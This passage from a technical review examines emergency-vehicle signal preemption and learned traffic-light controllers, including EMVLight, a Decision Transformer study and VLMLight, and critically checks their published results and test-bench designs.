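Someone could forge a priority request to get a green light, and a system that accepts any request in the right format would grant it. Coded identities help, and digital signatures with a time stamp also stop somebody from replaying an old message, but neither protects against a stolen transmitter. The operator can detect its use by comparing each request with the dispatch records, since an ambulance that is not on a call should not be requesting green. But if the software rejects every request it can't confirm, real ambulances lose their greens when the link to the dispatch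 centre fails. It seems better to check identity before granting a request and compare dispatch records afterwards, with an alarm for vehicles that send requests unusually often.

A forged request, like a false position report, cannot cause an unsafe display. At worst, a forger can repeatedly stop cross traffic, cut short a pedestrian's crossing time if the agency allows emergency requests to do so, and take the green from a real ambulance.

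### Measured effects

Agencies have long reported large benefits, mostly from their own records. Fairfax County, Virginia, reported saving 30 to 45 seconds at a single busy junction. Plano, Texas, reported that crashes involving emergency vehicles at junctions fell from 2.3 a year to fewer than one every five years. At the old rate, Plano would have expected eleven or twelve crashes in five years, so luck can't explain the drop. But the before-and-after count has no comparison group, so better sirens, new driving rules or changes in traffic might explain part of it.

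The Fairfax figure is plausible for a long red with a queue, but multiplying it by the number of signals on a route would overestimate the total. Many signals would have been green anyway, and at a quiet junction a crew that slows, checks for traffic and drives through loses only a few seconds.

Figures for bus priority sometimes appear next to preemption and can be mistaken for evidence about emergency vehicles. StateScoop's report on San Jose covers the city's emergency preemption, but the results it gives are for buses, which became 20 percent faster after a citywide rollout of bus priority. An earlier test on two routes halved the buses' waiting at red lights. The baseline for ambulances is also different, because they can already pass some red lights after checking and buses can't.

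### Detroit and Richmond

In September 2026, Detroit started a pilot in which fire and ambulance vehicles communicate with traffic signals before they arrive (CBS News, *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders get through traffic*, 2026). The reason is that not every driver pays attention to lights and sirens (Wolchek, *Detroit Fire Department uses new tech that turns traffic lights green*, 2026). The test involves the Corktown neighbourhood and two companies, Miovision and HAAS Alert (Ulcinaite, *When seconds count*, 2026). Miovision is also part of a much larger project in Harris County, Texas, where a 12-year partnership will upgrade 437 junctions (Baker, *Miovision, Harris County, TX, Emergency Service Districts to Upgrade 437 Intersections*, 2026).

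A small pilot can easily miss a real benefit. Response times vary a lot with distance and time of day. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a saving δ when individual times have a standard deviation σ, a study needs about

n = 15.7 · σ² / δ²

trips with preemption and as many without. If trips vary by 120 seconds and preemption saves 20, that is about 565 of each, which one neighbourhood may not produce for a long time. Timing each pass through a junction is far more efficient. If those times vary by 15 seconds and the saving is 10, 35 passes of each kind are enough.

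Richmond's larger programme will equip fire trucks and regional buses by spring 2027, but not ambulances or police cars, at least in the initial phase. The city attributes this to the available funding and its plan for introducing the technology. A $1.9 million federal grant and an equal amount from the city pay for the programme. The city plans to cover all 490 signalized junctions, at about $7,800 each, though that figure also includes traffic sensors.

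Chip Decker, who runs the Richmond Ambulance Authority, told Parker that he would have included ambulances. At a red light, his crews stop, switch off their emergency lights and wait, to avoid pushing drivers into the junction. They average 23 mph, which he blames on the frequent stops and the dense city. Raising that to 25 mph would save about 38 seconds on a three-mile trip. Decker has wanted a system like this since 2009, and the neighbouring counties of Chesterfield and Henrico began making the equipment standard in 2000, as Lazarus (2022) reported.

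Leaving the ambulances out is hard to defend on medical grounds, but it creates a comparison group, because fire trucks and ambulances use the same streets under the same weather and roadworks. If fire truck trips become 60 seconds shorter over the year after installation and ambulance trips 15 seconds shorter, the best estimate of the system's effect is 45 seconds. Ambulances that follow a fire truck to the same call would share some of its green lights and make the estimate too low, so the comparison should exclude those trips. Richmond has until spring 2027 to collect the "before" data.

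## Learned controllers that give way to emergency vehicles

A learned policy trained without ambulances treats one like any other car. Developers can suspend the policy while the ambulance passes, train it with a reward that gives extra weight to the ambulance's delay, or add a supervisor, a separate program that selects the junction's control mode at each moment. These designs differ mainly in the guarantees they provide and how much they disrupt other traffic.

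### Suspending the policy

In the simplest design, the signal controller runs its stored preemption plan and ignores the learned policy until the ambulance has gone. A four-way junction needs four stored plans, one per approach, and each can start from any of the eight legal pairs of signal phases, so an engineer can test the design almost completely with 32 cases. The agency can also replace the policy later without retesting the emergency response.

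A fixed override usually reacts to only one vehicle at one junction. It stops the cross traffic until the queue in front of the ambulance clears, and it does nothing about a jam two junctions further on.

The software around the policy may also treat the override as a fault. If the policy selects 2+6 while the preemption plan holds 4+7, the controller ignores the command. Zhang and colleagues' software, which stops when a phase change is 10 seconds overdue, would shut off during every 30-second preemption and stay off until another program restarted it. The software therefore needs a signal that marks the start and end of each preemption. It should also discard any command issued in between, since outdated commands did so much harm in the *Sim2Signal* tests.

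### Taking over again afterwards

When the policy resumes control, the traffic may be unlike anything in its training. In the preemption example, ten cars a minute arrive in each lane of the main road, so a red of 35 seconds leaves about six cars waiting per lane, a queue that occurs in any policy's training. After a missed release and a red of 90 seconds, 15 cars are waiting. If no lane held more than 12 cars in training, the policy bases its first choices after the override on untested estimates. The time inputs can also be out of range, because the side street's green has run for far longer than the policy would have allowed.

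The easiest remedy is to include interruptions in training. At random moments the simulator forces a preemption plan for a random duration, then returns control to the policy, which learns to clear the resulting queues. Like other domain randomization, this prepares the policy only for interruptions similar to the simulated ones.

An agency can also run actuated or max-pressure control first and switch back to the policy once the queues are within its training range. In the example, cars leave a lane every two seconds during green and arrive every six seconds, so a queue of 15 shrinks to 12 in nine seconds. Waiting that long has almost no downside, and the software only has to compare a few numbers with stored limits.

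### Weighing the ambulance in the reward

The alternative to suspending the policy is to teach it that ambulances matter. The delay reward described earlier can include a weight:

r = − (Σ d_v + W · d_e) / 300

Here d_v is the delay of ordinary vehicle v, d_e is the ambulance's delay and W is the weight. Suppose that keeping the main road green for ten more seconds delays the ambulance by ten seconds, while ending the green delays 30 cars by ten seconds each. Switching gives the policy a higher reward only if W is above 30. With any finite weight, the ambulance will wait if the queue is long enough. A weight of 1,000 would nearly remove that problem, but a 30-second ambulance delay would then carry a penalty of 100 points, compared with one or two for an ordinary step, and a network has trouble learning values of such different sizes.

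Ambulances are also rare. If one comes each hour and takes 30 seconds to approach, it is present less than 1 percent of the time, so developers have to simulate far more ambulances than a real junction serves.

The argument for this design is that a trained policy can clear the queue before the ambulance arrives, spread the disturbance over several junctions and choose a moment when the cross street is quiet. A fixed override can do some of this if it receives the ambulance's route, but an engineer has to write the rules.

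An agency can combine the two by letting the policy prepare the junction and keeping the override as a backstop. With the timings from the 450-metre example, the override has to start while the ambulance is still at least 120 metres away. This guarantees a green light, but the ambulance still loses time behind any cars the policy has failed to clear.

### EMVLight

The best-known learned system for emergency vehicles, *EMVLight*, chooses the ambulance's route as well as the signals. Su, Zhong and colleagues (2021) argue that the two should be chosen together, because giving an ambulance a green light changes the traffic on nearby roads and can make another route faster.

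Before the ambulance leaves, the program calculates the travel time from every junction to the destination. After that, each junction updates its own estimate from its neighbours:

ETA(i) = min over neighbours j of [ T(i, j) + ETA(j) ]

T(i, j) is the current travel time on the road from i to j. If junction A is 20 seconds away and 80 seconds from the destination, and junction B is 40 seconds away and 70 from the destination, the ambulance should go to A, for a total of 100 seconds instead of 110. If the road to A backs up and takes 35 seconds, going through B becomes faster. The driver gets a new instruction at most once per road, when the ambulance is halfway along it.

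Every junction has its own program, which receives the vehicle counts on its lanes, the ambulance's distance, the travel-time estimate and the same data from neighbouring junctions. Every five seconds it chooses one of the eight pairs. The reward depends on where the ambulance is.

| Junction | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| The one the ambulance is approaching | −1 |
| The next one on its route | −0.5 × pressure − 0.5 × share of the road between them that is full |
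| All others | −pressure |

Pressure here is the average imbalance in traffic density between each incoming lane and the lanes it feeds. If the next junction on the route has a pressure of 0.3 and the road leading to it is 60 percent full, its reward is −0.45. Emptying that road raises the reward, so the program learns to clear it before the ambulance turns into it. At the junction the ambulance is approaching, the reward is −1 whatever the lights do, so the program can reduce its total penalty only by getting the ambulance through sooner. In training, every program also receives a share of the other junctions' rewards, with a smaller share from those farther away. This discourages it from jamming its neighbours.

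This design relies on the learned policy to give the ambulance a green light and has no rule that forces one, so a real installation would still need a fixed override as a backup.

The first version cut the ambulance's travel time by an average of 18 percent on a simulated grid of 25 junctions, compared with baselines that updated the route during the trip. On a model of 48 junctions in Manhattan, the trip took 392 seconds, 10 percent less than with the best baseline. Every baseline used a rule-based program to extend greens along the ambulance's route, which was either fixed or regularly updated. The baselines used fixed-time, max-pressure or learned signal control.

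### EMVLight with room to pull over

*EMVLight* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), a longer paper on the same system, adds roads where cars can pull over onto a shoulder, parking lane or cycle lane. An ambulance travels at full speed if the number of cars n on the road satisfies

n ≤ k + C − k/l

where k is the road's normal capacity, l its number of lanes and C the extra room at the side. For a two-lane road that holds 40 cars and has room for 8 more, the limit is 40 + 8 − 20 = 28. With 28 cars on the road, everyone moves aside and the ambulance drives freely. With 29, it crawls along at the speed of the queue.

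The table gives travel times in seconds. The best baseline for the ambulance is not always the best one for all vehicles.

| Network | Ambulance, best baseline | Ambulance, EMVLight | All vehicles, best baseline | All vehicles, EMVLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, no room at the side | 220 | 195 | 355 | 335 |
| Same grid, some roads with room | 202 | 150 | 366 | 335 |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 320 | 195 | 366 | 331 |
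| Manhattan, 48 junctions | 501 | 293 | 855 | 782 |

EMVLight reportedly cut the ambulance's travel time by up to 42.6 percent, about the size of the Manhattan result. The two grid rows suggest that much of this gain comes from cars being able to pull over. Over four traffic patterns, EMVLight beat the best baseline by 8 to 14 percent when cars had no room to pull over and by 22 to 26 percent when they did. The system learned to thin out traffic on the roads ahead until the last few cars could get out of the way. In Hangzhou, it chose a longer route than the baselines did but still arrived first, because the ambulance could drive at full speed on more than half of it.

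These gains depend on every driver pulling over correctly as soon as there is space. On a real street, one confused driver can hold up the ambulance, and the sharp limit in the formula would become a gradual one. The baselines were also at a disadvantage because they recalculated the route only every 50 seconds. The stated reason is the computation needed for a full route search, but a modern computer can search a map of 48 junctions in a few milliseconds.

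On the Manhattan network, the baseline with max-pressure signals and route updates took 439 seconds in the first paper and 633 in the second, although the extra roadside room in the second should have made it faster. Something else in the set-up must have changed, perhaps the ambulance's route or speed, so the jump from a 10 percent gain to 42 percent can't come from the roadside room alone. Each network also had only one marked start and destination for the ambulance, so each result describes one trip, repeated in five runs with different random details.

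The figures for other drivers need similar care because they include only vehicles that finished their trips during the simulation, so a controller that strands cars in a side street can look better than it is. When the researchers removed the special reward for the next junction on the route, the ambulance's trip in Hangzhou took 60 percent longer, and the average trip for all vehicles rose from 331 to 443 seconds. One ambulance on a network of 16 junctions should not affect other traffic that much, so the retrained policies probably differed in general quality too.

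Max-pressure control was among the best baselines for ordinary traffic on most of the networks. Su and colleagues credit it with clearing the queues left after the ambulance has passed. Their averages cover the whole simulation, so they don't measure that recovery separately. The result still supports using max-pressure to take over after an override, because it isn't trained and so can't meet traffic outside its training range.

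*Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (Su, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, repeats the 2022 results and tests different weights for pressure and road-clearing in the reward. In its simulations of a single road, self-driving cars coordinated their lane changes with human drivers to open a lane for the ambulance, which cut its travel time by up to 40 percent. The benefit grew with the share of self-driving cars, so it is a distant prospect for most streets. The results also show that EMVLight makes a large assumption when it lets a lane open without such coordination.

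### A policy with an urgency setting

EMVLight learned by trying out signal choices in a simulator, and its balance between the ambulance and other traffic was fixed after training. Su, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, tried to avoid both limits with a Decision Transformer, a network that treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence. It trains on recorded episodes that list the state of the traffic, the phases chosen and the total reward from each point on, and learns which choices tended to come before which totals.

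In use, an operator types in a target for the total reward. After every step, the program subtracts the reward just received:

R(t + 1) = R(t) − r(t)

The reward is the distance the ambulance covered in metres, minus 0.01 for each queued car, plus 10 on arrival. If the target is 0 and the first step earns −9, the remaining target becomes 9, and the network selects actions associated with a total reward of 9 in the recordings. A high target should therefore make the controller give the ambulance green lights more aggressively, and a low one should leave more time for other traffic. A dispatcher could raise the target for a cardiac arrest and lower it for a routine transfer without retraining the network.

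The researchers trained the network on 5,000 simulated trips and tested it on a grid of 16 junctions. PPO in the table is an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, trained by trial and error in the same simulator.

| Controller | Ambulance travel time (s) | Delay per other vehicle (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time plan with preemption | 142.3 | 12.4 |
| Immediate green at every junction | 98.7 | 18.6 |
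| Max-pressure | 118.7 | 11.9 |
| PPO | 95.2 | 13.8 |
| Decision Transformer, target 100 | 72.4 | 16.8 |
| Decision Transformer, target 0 | 88.6 | 11.3 |
| Decision Transformer, target −100 | 108.7 | 8.2 |
| Decision Transformer, target −400 | 138.2 | 5.4 |

The main claim is that the learned controller cut the ambulance's travel time by 38 percent compared with fixed-time signals, from 142.3 seconds to 88.6. That baseline is weak, because its preemption reacted only when the ambulance was already close, and the ambulance stopped 4.2 times per trip. Compared with a plain override that gave an immediate green at every junction, the controller saved the ambulance 10 seconds, or 10 percent. Its larger benefit over the override was to other drivers, whose delay fell from 18.6 seconds to 11.3.

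That average combines unequal waits. With the target at 0, drivers at junctions along the ambulance's route waited 8 to 10 seconds on average, while those on the cross streets beside it waited 14 to 16. Ambulance routes in a real city converge on hospitals and stations, so drivers on the same side streets would have the longer waits every day.

In practice, learning from recordings also requires a simulator, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Of the 5,000 trips, 70 percent came from the immediate-green override, 15 percent from random signals and 15 percent from the override with random errors mixed in. With training on the override's trips alone, the ambulance took 118.5 seconds instead of 88.6. The method therefore needs records of bad signal control as well as good, and no city would run random signals on its streets to collect them.

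### Checking the Decision Transformer results

Several of the published figures contradict each other. The simulated roads are 300 metres long and the top speed is 15 metres per second, so the ambulance needs at least 20 seconds per road. Su and colleagues calculate a minimum of 120 seconds for a typical route of seven junctions and six roads. Their diagram of a trip along such a route shows the ambulance arriving after 87 seconds, which would require an average speed of 20.7 metres per second.

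They explain that route lengths vary and that 120 seconds belongs to the average route of six roads. But on a four-by-four grid of junctions, six roads is the longest direct route, from one corner to the opposite one. Their rule for choosing trips allows any two junctions at least two roads apart, which makes the average route 3.1 roads long and its minimum time about 62 seconds. An average of 88.6 seconds is then possible, but the trip in the diagram is not. A test on a straight road has the same problem. The ambulance reportedly passed eight junctions in 62.4 seconds, but it could cover at most 936 metres in that time, and eight junctions spaced as on the grid would span 2,100 metres.

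The recorded rewards don't fit the reward formula either. Even the shortest allowed trip earns 600 points for covering 600 metres, and the stated queue penalty of 0.5 to 3 points per step would subtract fewer than 300 over the longest recorded trip. The totals should therefore all be well above zero, but the researchers report totals from −1,487 to −198. If those totals are right, the default target of 0 is higher than the reward for any trip in the training data. The researchers attribute the gain to the network combining good decisions from different trips, which can happen. They also report erratic phase changes in about 2 percent of trips at a target of 100, which they suggest for cardiac arrests, and 8 percent at 150.

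The results for low targets are surprising, because low totals in the training data came mostly from random and faulty signals, which delay everyone. A network that imitates them should control traffic badly, yet at a target of −400, other drivers lost only 5.4 seconds each, less than half as much as under max-pressure control, which is designed to serve ordinary traffic. A variant with a separate limit on other drivers' delay reportedly kept that delay below 6 seconds while the ambulance took 82 to 86 seconds. If that were right, the variant would beat the standard version on both measures, and there would be little trade-off between them.

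The simulator also changes phase instantly, with no yellow or all-red. Each time step lasts five seconds, about as long as the clearance in the 450-metre example, so a controller that changed phase at every step would lose no green time in the simulator but would never show a green on a real street. Leaving out clearance could affect the ranking of the methods, because it helps those that switch most often the most, although Su and colleagues argue that it does not.

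To show that the simulator is realistic enough, the researchers ranked four controllers by ambulance travel time in both it and SUMO, and they report a rank correlation of 0.95. The comparison covered the fixed-time plan, the immediate-green override, max-pressure and a DQN, but not the Decision Transformer itself. With four items and no ties, their formula can only give values in steps of 0.2, so 0.95 requires two controllers to have tied exactly in one simulator. Even a perfect correlation would occur one time in 24 if the rankings were random.

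An adjustable urgency setting is still a sensible idea, and a developer could add one to EMVLight or to a simple weighted reward. But the comparison of 88.6 seconds with 142.3 is no evidence of how the method would perform at a real junction. A convincing test would run the method in SUMO with full clearance intervals and compare it with an override that receives the ambulance's route in advance.

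### VLMLight and the supervisor design

A supervisor lets the learned policy run in ordinary traffic and takes over only when something unusual happens. The simplest supervisor is a fixed override triggered by a radio request or infrared signal. *VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate one built from language models.

Cameras cover each approach, and a vision-language model describes in text the lanes, the congestion and any special vehicles in each view. A second language model uses these descriptions to choose between two modes. If the scene is ordinary, a policy trained with PPO picks the phase. If there is an ambulance or a crash, three further language-model steps pick it instead. The first groups the descriptions by phase, the second chooses a phase and writes a short explanation, and the third checks that the junction allows that phase at that moment.

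Wang and colleagues tested the system in simulations of three real junctions: a large crossroads in Songdo, South Korea, a narrow one with banned turns in Yau Ma Tei, Hong Kong, and a T-junction in Massy, France. Green lights lasted at least 10 seconds and yellow lights lasted 3 seconds. Emergency vehicles waited up to 65 percent less than with a learned policy alone, and ordinary traffic did less than 1 percent worse.

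The 65 percent figure is a best case from little data. Each junction had 30 minutes of traffic data, 20 for training and 10 for testing. The shortest green and yellow together last 13 seconds, so the ten-minute test allows at most 46 greens per junction, and an ambulance can be present for only some of them. Waiting time includes only the time a vehicle spends almost at a standstill, so an ambulance creeping along behind a queue adds nothing to it.

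The comparison also favours the supervisor, because neither the learned policies nor the conventional controllers (a fixed-time plan, a standard formula for green times and max-pressure) gave ambulances special treatment. Almost any system that reacts to an ambulance should beat them. An ordinary preemption plan would have been the right baseline, since it would show whether the language models add anything beyond reacting to the ambulance.

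### Seconds and sightings

Response time is the weak point of this design. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that language models that reason in several steps are usually orders of magnitude slower than learned policies, and their emergency branch runs five stages one after another. If each stage took two seconds, the decision would take ten, and an ambulance travelling at 15 metres per second would cover 150 metres before it was made. A simulator can pause its clock while the model works, so simulated tests may not show the effect of this delay.

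The cameras' short range makes this worse. At the typical range of about 60 metres given earlier, an ambulance is four seconds from the stop line when it first appears, but clearing a ten-car queue in time took 450 metres of warning. Better language models would not provide earlier warning, though cameras at the previous junction could.

The system also depends on its language models in ordinary traffic, because it uses them to describe the scene and pick a mode before it calls the fast policy. It would be safer to run the policy all the time and let the supervisor interrupt it, because a slow or crashed language model would then not affect the junction in normal traffic.

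Recognition errors are also a problem even when accuracy is high, because ambulances are rare. If the system checks the scene every 13 seconds, it makes about 277 checks an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would raise nearly three false alarms an hour. If one real ambulance passes in that hour, about three out of four alarms are false. Missing a real ambulance is worse for the patient, but lowering the alarm threshold to catch more ambulances also causes more false alarms, such as for white vans. The system also needs to distinguish an ambulance on a call from one driving back to its station with its lights off.

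A radio request avoids these problems because the vehicle identifies itself. Cameras are most useful for detecting what sends no request, such as an ambulance without a transmitter, a crash or a person lying in the road. Vision models have improved a great deal since 2025, so an agency could reasonably use one as a second source of alarms, with a fixed preemption plan to carry out the response.

### Using a language model to check the rules

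In its last step, VLMLight uses a language model to check whether the chosen phase is on the list of allowed phases. The table of compatible phases and the signal's timers are enough to check this exactly. A language model might be right 999 times out of 1,000 and fail on an odd wording, which at 20 emergency decisions a day would mean a mistake about every 50 days.

The fixed safety layers should keep such a mistake from producing conflicting greens. More likely, the controller rejects the request while the ambulance waits. Ordinary code would have caught the error and substituted a legal phase within a few milliseconds.

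Sorting the camera descriptions by phase is also a lookup, because the link between lanes and phases is fixed when the junction opens. The stored preemption plan usually determines the choice of phase too. A language model can help in situations that no rule covers, such as when an ambulance has to use the wrong side of the road because a fallen tree blocks its own. The model could choose from a short list of legal phases under a time limit, with the stored plan as the default if no answer arrives.

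## Testing a learned controller before installation

A design that appears safe can still fail because of a mislabelled lane or a timer set too short. An agency can look for such errors in four stages: traffic simulation, simulation with the controller's own software, bench tests with a real controller, and a trial in which the policy runs alongside the live controller without controlling the signals. The last two stages run no faster than real time, so it is best to find as many faults as possible in the first two.

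### Calibrated traffic simulation

Calibration means adjusting a simulator until its traffic behaves like the traffic on the street. Suppose a side street gets 30 seconds of green in each 90-second cycle, and twelve cars per lane arrive in that time. If simulated cars leave the queue two seconds apart, 13 can get through per green by the handbook rule of thumb, so the queue clears. If real drivers leave 2.4 seconds apart, only 11 get through, and after an hour 40 cars are waiting in each lane.

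Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calibrated a model of seven junctions on North Avenue in Atlanta. Six drones filmed the road on an April afternoon in 2023, and the researchers measured vehicle speeds and the gaps between vehicles. They then adjusted the desired speeds and three car-following settings in Vissim, a commercial traffic simulator, until the simulated traffic reasonably matched the footage.

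Their learned controller cut travel time along the corridor by 2 percent in the direction that the existing signals favour and by 24 percent in the other. It also beat the existing signals when the researchers raised traffic by 5 percent or lowered it by 10 percent. However, the traffic volumes came from one day, and the researchers acknowledge that it may differ from the typical day that the city's timings were designed for. The controller also received a count of every vehicle back to the previous junction, which ordinary detectors don't provide.

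Calibration covers only measured conditions. Drone footage of a normal afternoon doesn't show how drivers behave on ice, around a crash or when they hear a siren, so simulating an ambulance trip is still largely guesswork, even in a well-calibrated model.

### Adding the real controller's software

Some controller software also runs on an ordinary computer as an emulator. The signals on North Avenue in Atlanta use MaxTime software, and Kwesiga and colleagues loaded the street settings into one MaxTime emulator per junction. The simulated signals therefore had the same timings and logic as the real ones, which made them a much better benchmark than a simulator's default plan.

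The learned policy bypassed the emulators and set the lights directly in Vissim, using minimum greens and clearance times copied from the field settings. The study is therefore good evidence about the benchmark, but it did not test how MaxTime would handle the policy's requests. Running the policy through the emulator as well would have tested that.

Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, did run their policy through engineering software. Their simulator, LemgoRL, models one congested junction in the German town of Lemgo, with pedestrians, cyclists, lorries and buses. They counted traffic there for 70 minutes during an afternoon rush hour and turned the counts into arrival probabilities, so each simulated run differs slightly.

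Once a second, the policy requests a phase from a logic unit that traffic engineers wrote in LISA, a commercial package for designing signal programs. If the request would end a pedestrian green before its minimum time, the unit keeps the current phase. Otherwise, it runs the proper transition, with intervals that depend on the speed limit, the road users and the shape of the junction. Müller and colleagues intended to run the same unit on the street controller, so the simulation tests the rules that would apply there.

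In 20 test runs, vehicles waited 37.9 seconds on average under the learned policy, 63.1 under a rule that always served the longest queues and 96.1 under a fixed plan. The comparison did not include an actuated signal, which responds to demand, although the researchers note that most signals are of this kind. Pedestrians reportedly waited 2.0 seconds on average, against 16.2 under the fixed plan. The 2.0-second average tracks the first person waiting at each crossing and probably includes the many moments when nobody was waiting, so it does not measure a typical pedestrian's wait.

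The Lemgo junction also lacked the sensors to supply the policy's inputs, and the plan was to add cameras or radar. Later research used the same simulator. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added action masking, and *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (2023) used domain randomization.

LemgoRL's training also shows why developers train in software. The policy needed 2,000 episodes of 70 minutes each, or 97 days of traffic. A cluster of 32 processor cores finished the training in about 90 minutes, but a real controller runs in real time, so training on one would take the full 97 days.

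### The Vanderbilt test bench

In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, a real signal controller sets the lights for simulated cars. Zhang and colleagues at Vanderbilt University built a test bench of this kind in 2026 around an Econolite Cobalt, a commercial controller, in a cabinet with no lamps attached. They simulated a four-way junction in SUMO.

The software has three parts. The simulation calculates the traffic, the control module uses it to choose an action, and middleware sends the commands to the controller. The middleware converts each action into a pair of phases, one per ring, and sends it as a message in the standard NTCIP format. A single separate process reads the lights ten times a second and stores the result for the other parts to use, which avoids overloading the controller with requests.

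The middleware is always in one of three states:

| State | What it does | How it leaves the state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Accepts a command | A command arrives |
| On hold | Drops any new command and checks every 0.1 s whether the requested lights have appeared | The lights appear, or 10 seconds pass |
| Timeout | Sends no commands and stops reading the lights | Another program calls a recovery routine |

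A timeout also occurs if the controller fails to respond to five consecutive messages or the simulation falls behind the clock for five consecutive steps. The recovery routine rereads the current lights and returns the middleware to idle.

The middleware was on hold for 5.18 to 5.20 seconds at each phase change. The yellow and all-red intervals took up 5 seconds of this, and most of the rest came from checking only every 0.1 seconds. The middleware's own delay, from the policy's decision until a command was ready to send, averaged 0.65 to 0.87 milliseconds over 216 commands.

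That delay is negligible, but as the researchers point out, it excludes the controller's response and the clearance interval. The controller took 7.5 milliseconds to confirm one logged command. A phase change lasts about 6,000 times as long as the software delay, so faster software would hardly help an ambulance.

### What the bench means for an ambulance

The dropped commands matter more because an ambulance can arrive at any time, including during a 5.2-second hold. The policy on the bench chose a phase every 10 seconds, so its regular commands never fell within a hold. Suppose a phase change starts at second 0, and the middleware drops a command for the ambulance's phases that the software sends at second 1. If the software tries again at second 5.2, the controller finishes the bench's 3-second minimum green at second 8 and gives the ambulance a green at second 13. If the software waits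 for the next regular decision at second 10, the green comes at second 15. An ambulance moving at 15 metres per second would cover 30 metres in those two extra seconds. If nothing repeats the command, the ambulance gets no special green.

The hold can last much longer when the policy chooses the length of each green, because the middleware then stays on hold until that green has run out. With greens of up to 60 seconds, as on a main road, an ambulance could travel 900 metres before the middleware responded to it.

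A retry can also trigger a false alarm. With the bench's short settings, a valid command takes at most about 8 seconds to produce a green, within the 10-second limit. At the invented junction, a command sent just after a green begins takes 14.4 seconds. The middleware would time out and then ignore every later command, including the one that ends the ambulance's green. The limit has to exceed the longest legal wait at the junction where the software will run.

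If the software stops twice a day and takes ten minutes to recover each time, it is down for 1.4 percent of the day, and about 1.4 percent of ambulance requests will arrive while it is unavailable. Keeping that share below 1 in 1,000 allows only 86 seconds of downtime a day. Sending the ambulance's request straight to the controller's own preemption input avoids all these problems, and a bench test would be a good way to confirm this. The reported experiments covered ordinary commands, simulated errors and software delay.

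### The table with the wrong label

The conflict table that Zhang and colleagues printed for their middleware marks the compatible phase pairs as conflicts. Their bench switched between 1+5, 2+6, 3+7 and 4+8, all of which the table would reject, so the code can't have worked as the paper describes. The error is a danger to anyone who rebuilds the software from the paper.

It is better to test against a list of conflicts that another engineer draws up from the junction plan, because rereading the code against the same description would not reveal which of the two was wrong. Each command names one phase from each ring, so there are only 16 possible commands, 8 legal and 8 conflicting. Sending one every ten seconds takes less than three minutes. The settings of the malfunction management unit should also come from the junction plan. If somebody copies them from the middleware's table, the cabinet's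 last safeguard will repeat any mistake in that table.

### Minnesota's max-pressure tests

Researchers at the University of Minnesota have taken max-pressure control through the same stages, starting with a calibrated simulation of seven junctions in Hennepin County. *Investigating Max Pressure Traffic Signal Timing* (Minnesota Transportation Research, 2023) reports that average delay and the delay in the worst lane fell at most junctions, while a few served fewer vehicles.

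Stern, Levin and Kiani (2024), in *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads*, then connected SUMO to a Q-Free controller. Their program calculated the phase at each time step, sent it to the controller and read back what the controller displayed. This was a year and a half before the Vanderbilt paper described its bench as the first for real-time phase control. The Vanderbilt bench supports more kinds of action, though, and its paper describes the error handling in more detail.

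The main test ran for two hours and used two one-way streets, with 600 vehicles an hour on one and 300 on the other. The controller displayed the phases that the program requested. However, the test had only two movements, so it could not exercise the ring-and-barrier structure. The team later demonstrated the system with a model of a real junction in Rogers, Minnesota.

Stern and colleagues conclude that max-pressure can run safely on Hennepin County's signal hardware, but their final chapter mentions that the county uses neither the Q-Free controller nor the brand of video detector assumed in the demonstration. They also had no real queue data, so they generated synthetic readings in a format that the detector's makers had described. The tests are good evidence that a standard controller can follow max-pressure commands, but weaker evidence about the equipment in the county's signal cabinets.

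Tests of emergency preemption, pedestrian calls, flashing yellow arrows and flashing red were left for a third phase, which would start at one junction and then move to a corridor of three to five. These functions are the most likely to interfere with an outside program, so the remaining tests matter more than the completed ones.

The same document shows how a benefit estimate can overstate a simulated gain. Simulated delay had fallen by 47 percent, and Stern and colleagues applied that figure to an entire 24-minute commute for 600,000 workers. This gives 112,800 hours saved a day, enough to pay for the equipment in about four days. But the simulation measured delay at signals, not the time spent driving between them. If signals account for a tenth of the commute, the equipment takes about 40 days to pay for itself. That is still an excellent return, if the controller reduces delay as much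 on real streets as it did in simulation.

### Running beside the live controller

In the last stage before installation, often called shadow operation, the policy receives live readings from the junction and records what it would do while the existing controller keeps running the lights. This tests the parts that earlier stages replaced with simulated data, such as the cameras, the radio reports and the wiring between them.

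Many faults show up quickly. If an installer has swapped two camera lanes, the policy will choose green for the wrong approach. The log can also reveal late readings, program crashes and queues longer than any in training. With one decision every ten seconds, a junction records 8,640 decisions a day, and the agency can check all of them against the table of compatible phases.

Shadow operation can't measure the delay a learned controller would cause, because the recorded traffic results from the old controller's decisions. Suppose the policy would give the side street a green at second 20, but the live controller keeps the main road green until second 45. At second 30, the policy receives a queue that its own choice would already have cleared. Engineers can see in the log that the two controllers disagree, but not which one is right. An agency can partly get around this by running both controllers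 on the recorded arrivals in a calibrated simulator.

Real ambulances will also pass during this period, and the existing preemption plan will serve them. Without putting any ambulance at risk, an agency can learn from the log whether the policy's software treats the preemption as a fault and what it chooses afterwards.

### Proving a property for every input

Unlike testing, which samples the possible inputs, formal verification covers all of them within a stated range. For a policy f, an engineer chooses a set of inputs X and a set of forbidden outputs Y. A verifier must then find a violation, meaning an x in X for which f(x) is in Y, or prove that none exists.

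Suppose the policy should always switch to the side street when its queue s is between 10 and 20 cars and the main road's queue m is between 0 and 2. A toy network calculates

h1 = max(0, s − m)

h2 = max(0, 2 − m)

D = h1 − 2 · h2 − 4.5

and switches when D is above zero. Over the whole range, h1 is at least 8 and h2 at most 2, so D is at least 8 − 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. This bound doesn't settle the question, because h1 is 8 only when m is 2, and h2 is 2 only when m is 0. The verifier therefore splits the range at m = 1. In the lower half, h1 is at least 9, so D is at least 0.5. In the upper half, h2 is at most 1, so D is at least 1.5. Both bounds are positive, which proves the property for every queue in the range.

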